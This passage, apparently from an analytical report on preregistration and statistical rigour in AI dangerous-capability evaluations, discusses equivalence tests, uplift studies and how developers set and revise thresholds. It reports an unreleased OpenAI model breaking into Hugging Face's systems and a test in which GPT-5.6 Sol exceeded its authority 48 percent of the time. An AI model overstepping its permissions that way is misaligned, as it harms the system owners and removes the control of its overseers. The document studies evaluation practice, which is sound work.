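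Unregistered studies get the same scrutiny. Simine Vazire, the journal's editor-in-chief, explains that otherwise registering would only expose researchers to more criticism, which would give them a reason not to do it. Any scheme that penalises visible deviations needs a similar rule. However, the journal does not seem to have published any evidence on whether disclosure has improved. Claesen and colleagues' audit would make a convenient baseline, but a before-and-after comparison couldn't fully separate the policy's effect from that of other changes in psychology over the same years.

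### Randomised trials of registration practices

Reviewers cause some deviations by asking for new analyses after everyone has seen the results. The Center for Open Science is testing a remedy in *The Registered Revisions Project*. When a reviewer asks for new data or analyses, the project randomly assigns the manuscript to one of two groups. In one, review continues as usual. In the other, the authors submit a plan for the extra work, and if the journal approves the plan, it accepts the paper in principle before they do the work. This policy applies the main idea of a registered report to the last part of a study.

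Seven journals took part in a pilot. By the end of May 2025, the project had randomised 24 manuscripts, and five had reached a final decision. The pilot shows that journals can run the procedure, but the project has published no results on its effects. Its main outcome is the time from submission to final decision. It also tracks how often authors report null results, which is more relevant to bias, but it doesn't list whether authors keep to their plans as an outcome. The center had earlier proposed randomising registered reports. Such a trial would help explain why registered reports have far fewer positive results than ordinary papers, but no results from one seem to have appeared.

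The most informative experiment so far comes from economics. In *Beyond Publication Bias*, Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues (2026) extracted 5,048 hypotheses from the registrations of 317 randomised trials that economists had registered with the American Economic Association between 2015 and 2017. Eight or nine years after registration, the average trial had results available for only 42 percent of its hypotheses. Trials with a detailed analysis plan did little better than the others (44 percent, against about 41 percent). Trials with more than ten hypotheses had results for 32 percent of them, compared with about 50 percent for trials with ten or fewer.

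Some of the missing hypotheses may be the team's misreadings. When authors checked the team's wording of 620 hypotheses, they agreed with 82 percent.

The team then randomly divided the trials into four groups. It left one group alone and, for the other three, emailed the trials' authors to ask for the missing results.

| Group | What the authors received | Authors who sent an informative reply | Increase in hypotheses with results | Increase in missing hypotheses explained |
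|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Encouragement and a blank results form | 29% | 0.4 points | 4.3 points |
| Engagement | The same, with the form already filled in as far as possible | 60% | 6.9 points | 11.9 points |
| Resources | The filled-in form and an offer of 30 hours of research assistance or $1,500 | 50% | 5.5 points | 6.9 points |

The blank form had almost no effect on the number of results available. The filled-in form listed each hypothesis as the team understood it, with the closest result the team had found, and asked authors to correct it or explain what was missing. In the two groups that received this form, taken together, the share of hypotheses with results rose by 6.2 percentage points (standard error 1.5). Authors also explained why results were missing for another 9.4 percent of hypotheses. Together, these make up 28 percent of the hypotheses that had lacked results.

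The offer of help had no detectable additional effect. Fourteen teams expressed interest, six used the research assistance and nobody took the money. Authors may have had enough resources already, or may no longer have cared enough about an old study to accept help with it.

The 6.2-point gain also overstates how much new information researchers disclosed. About 56 percent of the newly available results already existed somewhere but were so hard to find that the team had missed them, and the team had set aside another 19 percent as inconsistent with the registration. The gain was 2.5 points when counting only results that had not been available before. Making existing results easier to find is still useful.

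About 64 percent of the results available at the start of the experiment were null, and the share among the newly available ones was similar. This is mildly reassuring, although the new results came from only 27 trials, run by researchers who were willing to cooperate. The most common explanation for a missing result was that researchers had carried out the intervention but had no data on that outcome. For about a fifth of the hypotheses with an explanation, they had the data but hadn't done the analysis. Similar requests might recover more results if they arrived within a year or two of the study, while the researchers still remember where everything is.

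## What a fixed plan can guarantee when the hoped-for result is negative

Holding researchers to their plans is worthwhile only if a study that follows its plan deserves more trust. It does when the concern is false positives, because a fixed plan mathematically limits their rate to the one the researcher states. But a developer testing for dangerous capabilities usually benefits from a false negative, and a fixed plan limits false negatives only if it contains the right kind of test.

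### How a plan controls false positives

In the earlier example of a useless treatment with five health outcomes, the chance of at least one false positive was 23 percent. For k independent tests at the 5 percent level, the chance is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which reaches 40 percent for ten tests and 92 percent for fifty. Analyses of the same data usually overlap, so in practice the chance rises more slowly than this.

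A plan that names one test brings the false positive rate back to 5 percent, because only one result counts. The researcher can run other tests too, but can't present one of them as the main result. A plan can also allow several tests and make each one stricter. The *Bonferroni correction* does this by dividing the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, each has to reach p < 0.005, and the chance of any false positive is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or 4.9 percent.

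The correction only works if the researcher counts every test. Readers of an unregistered study have to take that count on trust.

### When a low score is the prize

Suppose a developer gives its model 100 tasks, each an independent trial, and considers the model dangerous if it can solve 60 percent or more. If the model's true success rate is 65 percent, a finding that it is not dangerous would be a false negative.

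If the developer clears every model that scores below 60, the chance of a false negative is 12.5 percent, the binomial probability of 59 or fewer successes. If the developer does five independent runs and reports only the lowest score, the chance rises to 1 − 0.875⁵, or 48.7 percent.

A plan that commits the developer to a single run would bring the risk back down to 12.5 percent, which is still high. Nothing in the rule keeps the risk low, because the rule treats a failure to show danger as evidence of safety. A model with a true rate of exactly 60 percent would score below 60 percent in 46 percent of runs.

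A better rule is to assume that the model can solve at least 60 percent of tasks, and to clear it only if its score would be improbable if that were true. At the 5 percent level, the highest score that clears a model is 51, because a model that solves exactly 60 percent of tasks would score 51 or lower 4.2 percent of the time, and 52 or lower 6.4 percent of the time.

| True success rate | Cleared if below 60, one run | Cleared if below 60, lowest of five runs | Cleared if 51 or lower, one run | Cleared if 51 or lower, lowest of five runs |
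|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% (dangerous) | 12.5% | 48.7% | 0.27% | 1.4% |
| 60% (dangerous) | 46% | 95% | 4.2% | 19% |
| 55% | 82% | over 99% | 24% | 75% |
| 50% | 97% | over 99% | 62% | 99% |
| 45% | over 99% | over 99% | 90% | over 99% |

The stricter rule helps far more than fixing the number of runs, at least for the model at 65 percent. But the developer still has to fix the number of runs, because for a model at the threshold, picking the lowest of five scores raises the risk from 4.2 to 19 percent. A developer that wanted to use its lowest score could do so honestly by lowering the passing mark to 48, which brings the risk back to 4.9 percent.

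The stricter rule often fails to clear safe models. A model with a true rate of 50 percent is well under the threshold, yet it passes only 62 percent of the time. The developer can fix this with a bigger test. With 400 tasks, a model passes if it solves at most 223, or about 56 percent, and the same model passes 99 percent of the time. The stricter rule therefore gives a developer with a safe model a reason to run a large test, whereas the first rule favored a small, noisy test for a developer with a dangerous model.

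These figures assume that every run is a fresh draw, which exaggerates what a developer can gain by rerunning the same tasks. Suppose the model always solves 50 of the 100 tasks, never solves 20 and has an even chance of solving each of the other 30. Its average score is still 65, but it scores below 60 in only 2 percent of runs, and the lowest of five runs is below 60 about 10 percent of the time. But developers can also vary the prompts, the tools and the version of the model, which may change scores much more than repeating an identical run does.

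### Equivalence tests and the choice of limit

The rule with a passing mark of 51 is one half of an equivalence test. A full equivalence test sets a limit on each side of zero and uses two one-sided tests, one to reject effects at or above the upper limit and one to reject those at or below the lower limit. The researcher can claim equivalence only if both tests succeed. At the 5 percent level, this is the same as requiring the whole 90 percent confidence interval to lie between the limits. For dangerous capabilities, only the upper limit matters, as in a non-inferiority trial, because the concern is that a model could make people better at building weapons.

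*Quality Perceptions and Intended Engagement in Response to AI-Generated and AI-Assisted News* (2024) shows how an equivalence test differs from an ordinary significance test. The study compared reactions to news written by people, by AI, or by people with AI help, and set its equivalence limits at 0.20 points either way on five-point scales. On a question about future reading, the AI-assisted and AI-generated groups differed by 0.154 points, with a standard error of 0.124. This difference is not significant, and many researchers would have reported no difference. But the 90 percent interval runs from about −0.36 to 0.05, so the difference could easily be larger than 0.20, and the equivalence test failed. For credibility, the same groups differed by 0.005 points with half the standard error, and the test succeeded.

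In an ordinary test of whether a model helps people do harm, the 5 percent significance level limits false alarms, and low power makes it easy to miss real danger. In the equivalence test, the 5 percent level instead limits the chance of wrongly declaring a model safe, and low power makes safe models more likely to fail.

The amount of data the test needs depends heavily on the limit. If a model's true solve rate is 50 percent, a developer needs roughly 270 tasks to have a 95 percent chance of showing that the rate is below 60 percent. If the true rate is 55 percent, the developer needs about 1,060. For two-sided tests, *Non-Inferiority and Equivalence Tests in A Sequential Multiple-Assignment Randomized Trial (SMART)* (2017) shows that the required sample depends on the limit and the true difference separately, as well as on the gap between them, so planners have to guess the true difference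 before they start.

As with the margin in a drug trial, researchers have to fix the limit before they see the data. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) tested whether the hiring system's error rate changed how much job seekers valued five safeguards, such as a right of appeal. At the preregistered limit of 0.05, four of the five passed the equivalence test. At 0.03, only two would have passed, and one of the two that dropped out would have missed by 0.0004. Both limits look reasonable, and a reader who didn't know which one the researchers had preregistered would have no good way to choose between them.

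In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed statistical advice for uplift studies. They measure uplift as the performance of people with the model divided by the performance of people without it. Because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, they want studies large enough to have 95 percent power, at the 5 percent significance level, to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. When a result is not significant, they ask for an equivalence test with limits set in advance. They also want lenient corrections for multiple tests, and they want studies to report both corrected and uncorrected p-values. To keep sensitive protocols out of public view, they propose that national AI safety institutes run a secure registry and review the methods before data collection.

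Most of this seems right, and published studies have fallen well short of it. Vaccaro and colleagues list one evaluation, on acquiring a virus, that had only eight people in each group. A study of that size has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large. Anthropic's tests of help with acquiring bioweapons found a significant uplift ratio of 2.5 for Claude Opus 4 and a non-significant 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4, but Anthropic didn't state how many people took part. The Sonnet 4 result is weak evidence that the model doesn't help, since the measured increase was 70 percent.

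Their example of an effect worth worrying about, a ratio of 5 or more, is harder to defend. If people succeed 30 percent of the time without the model, the ratio can't go above 3.3 even if everybody with the model succeeds. None of the ratios they list is above 2.5. A ratio of 5 can also describe a rise from 1 to 5 percent or from 20 to 100 percent, which are very different dangers. A plan would do better to state its limit as a success rate or give the expected baseline along with the ratio.

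Their error rates are also less cautious than they sound. The usual 80 percent power leaves a 20 percent risk of missing an effect, compared with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. Raising power to 95 percent makes the two risks equal. If a miss is worse, it would make sense to accept a higher risk of false alarms, say 10 or 20 percent, which would also allow smaller studies.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view. After trying a laboratory protocol on volunteers, the researchers concluded that statistical power and formal hypothesis tests don't make sense for uplift studies. They prefer to describe in detail how a model changes the way people work, and they say nobody currently needs a single yes or no from such a study. Description is surely more useful for learning *why* a model helps, and a small study can do it well.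 But developers do have to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and if the study has no rule for that, someone will make the decision after reading the descriptions.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) objects to calling these "uplift" studies because the word assumes an improvement, which can bias how researchers design and report the work. The objection is fair for studies of AI at work, where a model may well make people perform worse, but in safety testing the assumption mostly errs on the side of caution.

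### OpenAI's biological threat study

People interpreted one of the first large uplift studies, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), differently depending on whether they thought a correction for multiple tests was appropriate. The study tested GPT-4, which is long out of date, but evaluations of newer models can face the same statistical problem.

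OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. The experts with GPT-4 got a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. Everyone did five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and graders who didn't know who had used the model scored the answers out of ten.

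With GPT-4, accuracy was 0.88 points higher on average for the experts and 0.25 points higher for the students. OpenAI ran one-sided tests for each measure, task and group, applied a Bonferroni correction, and found nothing significant. It concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift". In a footnote, OpenAI adds that "this difference" would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and so made no correction, but it doesn't specify whether it means the difference for the experts, the students or both.

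OpenAI didn't state how many comparisons it corrected for. If it counted every combination of five measures, five tasks and two groups, there were 50, and each needed p < 0.001. With 25 people per group, that would cut the chance of detecting a true effect of 0.7 standard deviations from about 79 percent to 23 percent. In most of science, a Bonferroni correction makes it harder for researchers to get the result they want, but here it made a null result, which suited the company, more likely.

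Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the correction was a mistake. He said it guards against searching through many comparisons for a significant result, whereas this study had one obvious question, whether people were more accurate with the model. He called the outcome the opposite of p-hacking, though probably not deliberate, and wanted a larger follow-up with a single preregistered test.

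Two of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. On each of the five tasks, more experts scored at least 8 out of 10 with the model than without it, and Marcus compares this to five coins all landing heads, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so if chance put slightly better biologists in the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to do better on all of them. Marcus also points out that on one task, four times as many experts reached that score with the model, but the counts were four out of 25 and one out of 25. If the model made no difference, a split at least that favorable to it would happen about 17 percent of the time.

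The main objection is a good one, but Marcus chose total accuracy as the obvious test after seeing the results, just as OpenAI could have chosen its correction after seeing them. There is no sign that either did this to get a particular answer. If OpenAI had publicly named total accuracy as its main outcome before the study, there would have been little to argue about.

It would still have been a weak study for showing safety. OpenAI acknowledged that with 100 participants it could detect only very large effects, and that false negatives may do much more harm than false positives in this kind of work. It also had no limit for an equivalence test, because it found it hard to say how much extra accuracy would be dangerous. If it had set the limit at one point, the experts' observed gain of 0.88 would have needed a standard error below about 0.07 to show that their true gain was under the limit.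 With groups of 25, this would be possible only if everyone in a group got almost the same score.

### Whether registration makes a test better

Critics of preregistration mostly accept the arithmetic. They deny that a test becomes any better because somebody registered it.

Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021), in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, argue that a valid test doesn't need registration. If a researcher sees which of two groups has the higher average and then tests whether that group is really higher, using the usual one-sided cutoff of 1.645 standard errors, the false positive rate is 10 percent instead of 5. Raising the cutoff to 1.96 brings the rate back to 5 percent, even though the researcher took the hypothesis from the data. In general, researchers can use the data to make choices as long as they adjust the test for how they made them.

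The passing mark of 48 for the lowest of five runs is the same sort of adjustment. It makes the test valid even if the developer picks the run after seeing all five scores, but anyone checking the result has to know that there were five runs. So Devezer and colleagues are right about the mathematics, but such an adjustment only helps an outsider who can find out what the developer did. They recognise that registration has social benefits, including transparent reporting and a record of studies that never appear in journals. For dangerous capability evaluations, these may be most of the benefit.

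They also show that registering a bad plan doesn't fix it. In their simulations, a researcher who registers a test for normally distributed data and sticks to it gets too many false positives when the data aren't normally distributed. The rule with a passing mark of 51 could fail in a similar way. Suppose the 100 tasks are really 20 sets of five near-duplicates, and a model solves either all or none of each set. A model with a true rate of 60 percent would then pass 24 percent of the time, not 4.2 percent, so the developer could follow its plan exactly and still underestimate its error rate.

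Szollosi and colleagues (2020), in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, go further. They reject both the strong claim that registration solves statistical problems and the weaker one that it nudges people to think harder. In their view, what we can learn from a test depends on how well the statistical model matches a theory, and registering the test doesn't improve the match. In a follow-up post, *Unpacking the Disagreement*, Donkin and Szollosi give the example of a strong correlation between two columns of an unlabelled dataset, which means very little until somebody explains what the columns are and why the pattern should appear again. They add that researchers' preferences shape the question and the design before there is anything to register, and that a good explanation is just as good whether someone thought of it before or after the experiment.

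The point about design applies to AI developers, who could register an easy test and pass it honestly. In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, Maziarz makes a related argument about science as a whole, that registration restricts p-hacking but doesn't change researchers' incentives. An equivalence test does remove one bad incentive, because a small sample no longer helps a developer get the result it wants. But weak elicitation still helps, because it lowers the success rate that the test measures.

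Donkin and Szollosi's claim that timing is irrelevant is less persuasive here. It assumes that everyone can see what happened in the experiment, and they think researchers will be open about this if someone explains why it matters. But the economists who received a blank form and some encouragement reported hardly any more results than those who heard nothing. A company with a product to release seems unlikely to do better.

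Defenders have moved towards a more modest claim. *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile*, a reply in the same journal, says in its abstract that the benefit is a clearer line between planned and unplanned research, and grants that reporting both well takes judgement. The psychologist Daniël Lakens relies on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a *severe test*. A claim has passed a severe test if the test would very probably have gone against it had it been false. Mayo (2026), in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, quotes Lakens and colleagues as saying that registration lets other scientists judge how severe a test was. On this view, the severity comes from the test itself, and the plan allows outsiders to assess it.

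Severity explains well what is wrong with clearing a model that scores 59. If the model's true rate were 60 percent, it would score higher than 59 only 54 percent of the time, so a score of 59 barely tests the claim that the model is below the threshold. The same model would score higher than 51 in 96 percent of cases, so a score of 51 tests the claim much more severely.

It also explains why some unplanned findings are convincing. Mayo once worked out what had dented a parked Camaro by looking for a car whose tail fin fitted the dent. She used the dent both to form her hypothesis and to support it, but hardly anything else could have left that shape. Similarly, if a developer noticed, outside any plan, that its model had written working code for a serious cyberattack, it would be foolish to ignore this just because nobody had registered it.

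Some statisticians reject this framework. According to the *likelihood principle*, the evidence lies entirely in the observed data, so it makes no difference whether researchers had planned to stop after 100 tasks or stopped when they liked the score. Mayo replies that stopping at a convenient moment makes a wrong conclusion more likely. The disagreement matters less for hidden runs, because someone who accepts the likelihood principle would still want to see all five runs, since the other four are also data.

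A developer that wants a severe test should sometimes deviate from its plan. Lakens (2024), in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration*, argues that a deviation can make a test more or less severe, and can make the conclusion more valid. Acceptable reasons include unforeseen events, errors in the plan and false assumptions. Devezer and colleagues are wary of this flexibility, and complain that the slogan "a plan, not a prison" encourages people to change their analysis after seeing the data without adjusting for the change.

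Both have a point, and in a test for dangerous capabilities it helps to ask whether the deviation raises or lowers the score. Suppose a server fails and ten tasks time out. Counting them as failures might strictly follow the plan, but rerunning them makes a false negative less likely, because the model may be able to complete them.

Now suppose the model scores 55 out of 100, too high to pass, and the developer then discovers that ten of the tasks the model solved had leaked into its training data. Removing them leaves 45 out of 90, just low enough to pass at the same 5 percent level. The developer may be right to remove them, since a memorised answer is poor evidence of ability. But it looked for leaks after a bad result, and it may not have looked as hard after a good one. A careful plan would have included a rule for leaked tasks. Without such a rule, the developer should publish both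 scores and say when it found the leak.

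## What AI developers fix in advance and what their reports show

A passing mark on a safety test protects people only if the developer commits to it before seeing the score. AI developers decide much in advance, including which dangers they will test for and roughly which safeguards each one calls for. But they seldom publish in advance which results would show that a model is dangerous, so outsiders usually can't tell whether different scores would have led to a different verdict.

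### Thresholds in words

Frontier safety frameworks mostly define their thresholds in words. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework defines a "Critical Capability Level" as one at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (AI that speeds up AI research). According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, with suitable tools and access, it can find new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them with little human direction.

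This describes the danger clearly enough, but two careful evaluators could still disagree about whether a model had reached it. Suppose a model breaks into three of ten well-defended test systems, needing about fifty attempts for each. One evaluator might think three systems are "many" and the other might not. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post about the 2025 version, criticizes the framework for including hardly anything about the tests themselves. Readers have to look those up in each model's system card, which comes out after the developer has the results.

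*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic did best with 34 percent, Cohere did worst with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development.

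The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since the other industries have had decades to develop their rules. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would still score only 54 percent. The scores also measure what companies have written down, and a company with a vague framework may still test its models carefully. But if it didn't, an outsider would have trouble showing that it broke a commitment.

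### Criterion 6(ii)

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for how developers should report chemical and biological benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The team drew it up in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The checklist covers only reporting quality, so a bad test can do well on it if the developer describes the test fully.

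Criterion 6(ii) comes closest to preregistration. At a minimum, developers must state what evidence could have significantly changed their conclusion. If they decided that a model was below a threshold, they must give the combination of results that would have put it above. For full credit, they must also state whether they had registered this interpretation beforehand, either in public or with a credible third party. Read literally, this could give full credit to a developer that states it had not. Developers may still change their minds afterwards if they acknowledge it.

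McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary developer that had told the British and American government testing institutes what would raise its model's risk rating. At least three of these five things had to happen:

- The model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks.
- It raises novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points.
- Testers get past its safeguards at least 40 percent of the time.
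- Internal testers find a "major" increase in the threat in at least four scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel thinks a safe release needs stronger safeguards.

The last two depend on people's opinions. Developers often argue that they have to weigh the evidence as a whole. This example shows that they could do so and still register a rule, as long as they decided beforehand whom to ask and how many of them must agree.

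### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the standard with the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. Of the 23 criteria in their summary, 16 were partly met by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included 6(ii). No report gave an example question or full details of elicitation.

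The companies had already done some of the work for 6(ii). OpenAI used internal "indicative thresholds", scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold, but it didn't publish them. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark but didn't explain how it would combine the results, so readers couldn't work out how many benchmarks the model would have had to pass to change the verdict.

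A seemingly minor choice, such as the answer format, can change how two models compare on a test. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test asks models to troubleshoot problems in laboratory protocols. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks the single correct answer, and o3 scored 59 percent, the same as the earlier model o1. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, which requires them to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent while o1 scored 35 percent. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores in the easier format may have reached a ceiling.

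A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that the new model was no better at virology than the old one, although it got about a quarter more questions right on the harder test. OpenAI disclosed the format it used, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation, so OpenAI didn't depart from any agreed method. But a developer that tried both formats could report only the one that showed no progress. Registering the format in advance would rule this out.

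Google DeepMind compared its Gemini model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could tell that it was better than those models but not how good it was. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The experts had taken the harder version of the virology test, which makes the model look somewhat better than it should. Anthropic reported testing Claude Opus 4 on a private set of 33 questions about bioweapons but gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan something.

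Reed and colleagues graded companies against a standard that three of the team had helped write and that didn't exist when the reports came out. They handled the subjectivity of the scoring sensibly, by having two people score most of the evaluations independently and by sending the companies the judgements before publication. The audit covers only benchmarks, so a report that stated its falsifying conditions for an uplift study would have got no credit for doing so.

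### The same question in 2026

More recent reports are longer and show more clearly which tests mattered, but it is still hard to find in them what result would have changed the verdict.

In September 2026, Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of its CB-2 threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic treated its two automated tests as necessary but insufficient, so no score on them could have led it to conclude that the model had crossed the threshold, and its judgement depended on the expert opinions. To meet criterion 6(ii), Anthropic would need to say, for example, how many biologists would have had to rate the model's help as equal to a world-leading expert's, and whether it chose that number before they answered.

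OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High, but not Critical, for biology and chemistry. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews most major system cards, reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that scores fell slightly on the tests for the High level and rose slightly on those for the Critical level. Mowshowitz doubted that the model deserved a Critical rating but wasn't very confident. If OpenAI had published a passing mark for the Critical tests, readers could have seen how close the model was to it.

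The cybersecurity heading in OpenAI's card is looser than the biology headings because it refers to tests that "inform the assessment" of the Critical level rather than tests used to assess it. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several biology tests that OpenAI calls exploratory. In one of them, Bio-Probe, the model estimates how likely each of 21 experiments is to support a hypothesis. The experimental results come from seven academics and are unpublished. Developers need to be able to try new tests like this without letting them affect a rating. But calling a test exploratory after the model had scored alarmingly well on it would be much like demoting a safety outcome in a drug trial.

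Google sets an "alert threshold" below the Critical Capability Level. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a predecessor of Gemini 4, had reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level, according to a summary of its model card by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' policies. An alert threshold is more like a passing mark than a verbal description is, and outsiders could hold Google to it if the company published the score beforehand. It still doesn't specify what would move a model from the alert threshold to the critical level.

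### When the tests run out

A test stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the model, reports a score of 100 percent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. That test cannot show that Astra, or any stronger model, is below a threshold, so developers have to rely mostly on judgement.

In August 2026, before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that test results "in addition to expert assessments" had led it to conclude that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities. As in an equivalence test, OpenAI rightly put the burden of proof on showing that the danger was absent, and it treated the danger as real when the evidence didn't exclude it. By the time of release in September, it had rated the model Critical outright. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the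 stronger restrictions that came with the rating, such as stricter isolation and encryption of the model's files.

Expert opinion raised Astra's rating but kept Mythos 5.1 below its threshold, even though the model had passed the automated tests. Both judgements may be right. Experts can correct a test result in either direction, so it is important to know how the developer chose them and what it asked them.

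Anthropic has also relied on its own staff. In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, the company said that the model had saturated most of its automated tests of AI research ability, and that its verdict rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Even if the 16 had been a random sample, that result would be compatible with about 17 percent of all staff thinking it could. The employees were well placed to judge because they work with the models every day, but their employer wanted to release this one.

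In a later report, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 hadn't crossed the threshold for automating AI research, partly because it wasn't close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers. But by then the threshold was compressing two years of progress into one, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an outside summary of Anthropic's framework. A model might speed up research that much without replacing any employee, for example by running far more experiments for each of them. The comparison with staff is therefore useful evidence, but it isn't enough on its own to show whether a model has crossed the threshold.

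### Revising the rules

Developers have also rewritten their frameworks several times since early 2025. An announced revision is very different from an undisclosed deviation. Like researchers running clinical trials under CONSORT, developers should be free to correct a bad threshold if they disclose the change and when they made it.

| Date | Developer | Change | Timing and announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
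| April 15, 2025 | OpenAI | Dropped persuasion as a category, cut four risk levels to two, added a clause on rivals' releases | Published the day before it released o3 |
| September 22, 2025 | Google DeepMind | Sharpened its critical levels, described risk assessment in more detail | Announced in a blog post |
| Early 2026 | Anthropic | Adopted a third version, with regular risk reports | Claude Mythos Preview was the first model assessed under it |
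| April 17, 2026 | Google DeepMind | Added "tracked" capability levels and a governance section | Added a note to the 2025 blog post |
| By August 2026 | Anthropic | Updated its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Listed in a risk report, the month before the Mythos 5.1 report |
| August 18, 2026 | OpenAI | Announced that it was rewriting its framework | Came after it found that Astra might be Critical |

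OpenAI's 2025 revision attracted the most criticism. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing high-risk models with suitable safeguards, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The first change is smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards. The clause on rivals is more troubling, because it makes a release decision depend partly on what rivals have released, which no test of the model can measure. Stelling and colleagues warn that if several companies judge risk relative to their competitors, all of them could lower their standards together.

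OpenAI dropped persuasion because it didn't think the risks met its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and pointed to OpenAI's earlier Critical level for persuasion, at which a model could talk almost anyone into acting on a belief. OpenAI had presumably finished most of its testing of o3 by the day before release, so whoever approved the new rules could have known how the model did under the old ones, though the timing doesn't show that o3's results influenced the changes.

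The same revision didn't settle how OpenAI would respond to a model at the Critical level, as the post criticizing the 2025 framework noted. In May 2026, a companion document on legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026) still described the framework as the foundation of OpenAI's approach. This gap in the framework became important later, when Astra turned out to be close to Critical and an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, and had added stronger monitoring. OpenAI released Astra on September 3 and had planned to limit the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers at first.

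OpenAI was open about all this, and nobody could have written adequate rules for such a model in 2023. But OpenAI was still setting at least some of its requirements for a Critical model when it already had one and was close to launching it. Drug researchers who choose a non-inferiority margin after seeing the trial results face the same temptation to pick a standard they can meet. The requirements would have been easier to trust if OpenAI had set them in 2025, even provisionally.

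Google DeepMind's revisions have been less contentious. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. The company lists the dates of all four versions of its framework on one page. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers the April 2026 version an improvement overall, but calls its new governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement. It also notes that the April 2026 version was the only one without a press release.

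Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. They recommend change logs that include the reasons for each change, because otherwise outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat from a commitment.

Model reports do better than the frameworks here. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 opens with a list of corrections made two days after publication. One concerns the setting at which Fable 5 had done best on a benchmark. Anthropic also listed corrections for Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI corrected some of Astra's health scores after finding that it had set up the test incorrectly.

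Another of OpenAI's corrections concerned the timing of its alignment tests. OpenAI had built a new test, based on the Hugging Face break-in, of whether a model facing an impossible task would exceed its authority. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training, and how this type of test related to the training and to the break-in. These details matter because a perfect score means less if the developer had trained the model on similar situations. OpenAI also added that an absence of failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable.

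This kind of change log begins on publication day, so it doesn't record what the developer changed between planning the tests and reporting them. No one knows how many undisclosed deviations model reports contain, because an auditor can find one only by comparing the report with a plan. Claesen and colleagues excluded preregistrations that lacked basic details, and they would have had to exclude most of these evaluations too.

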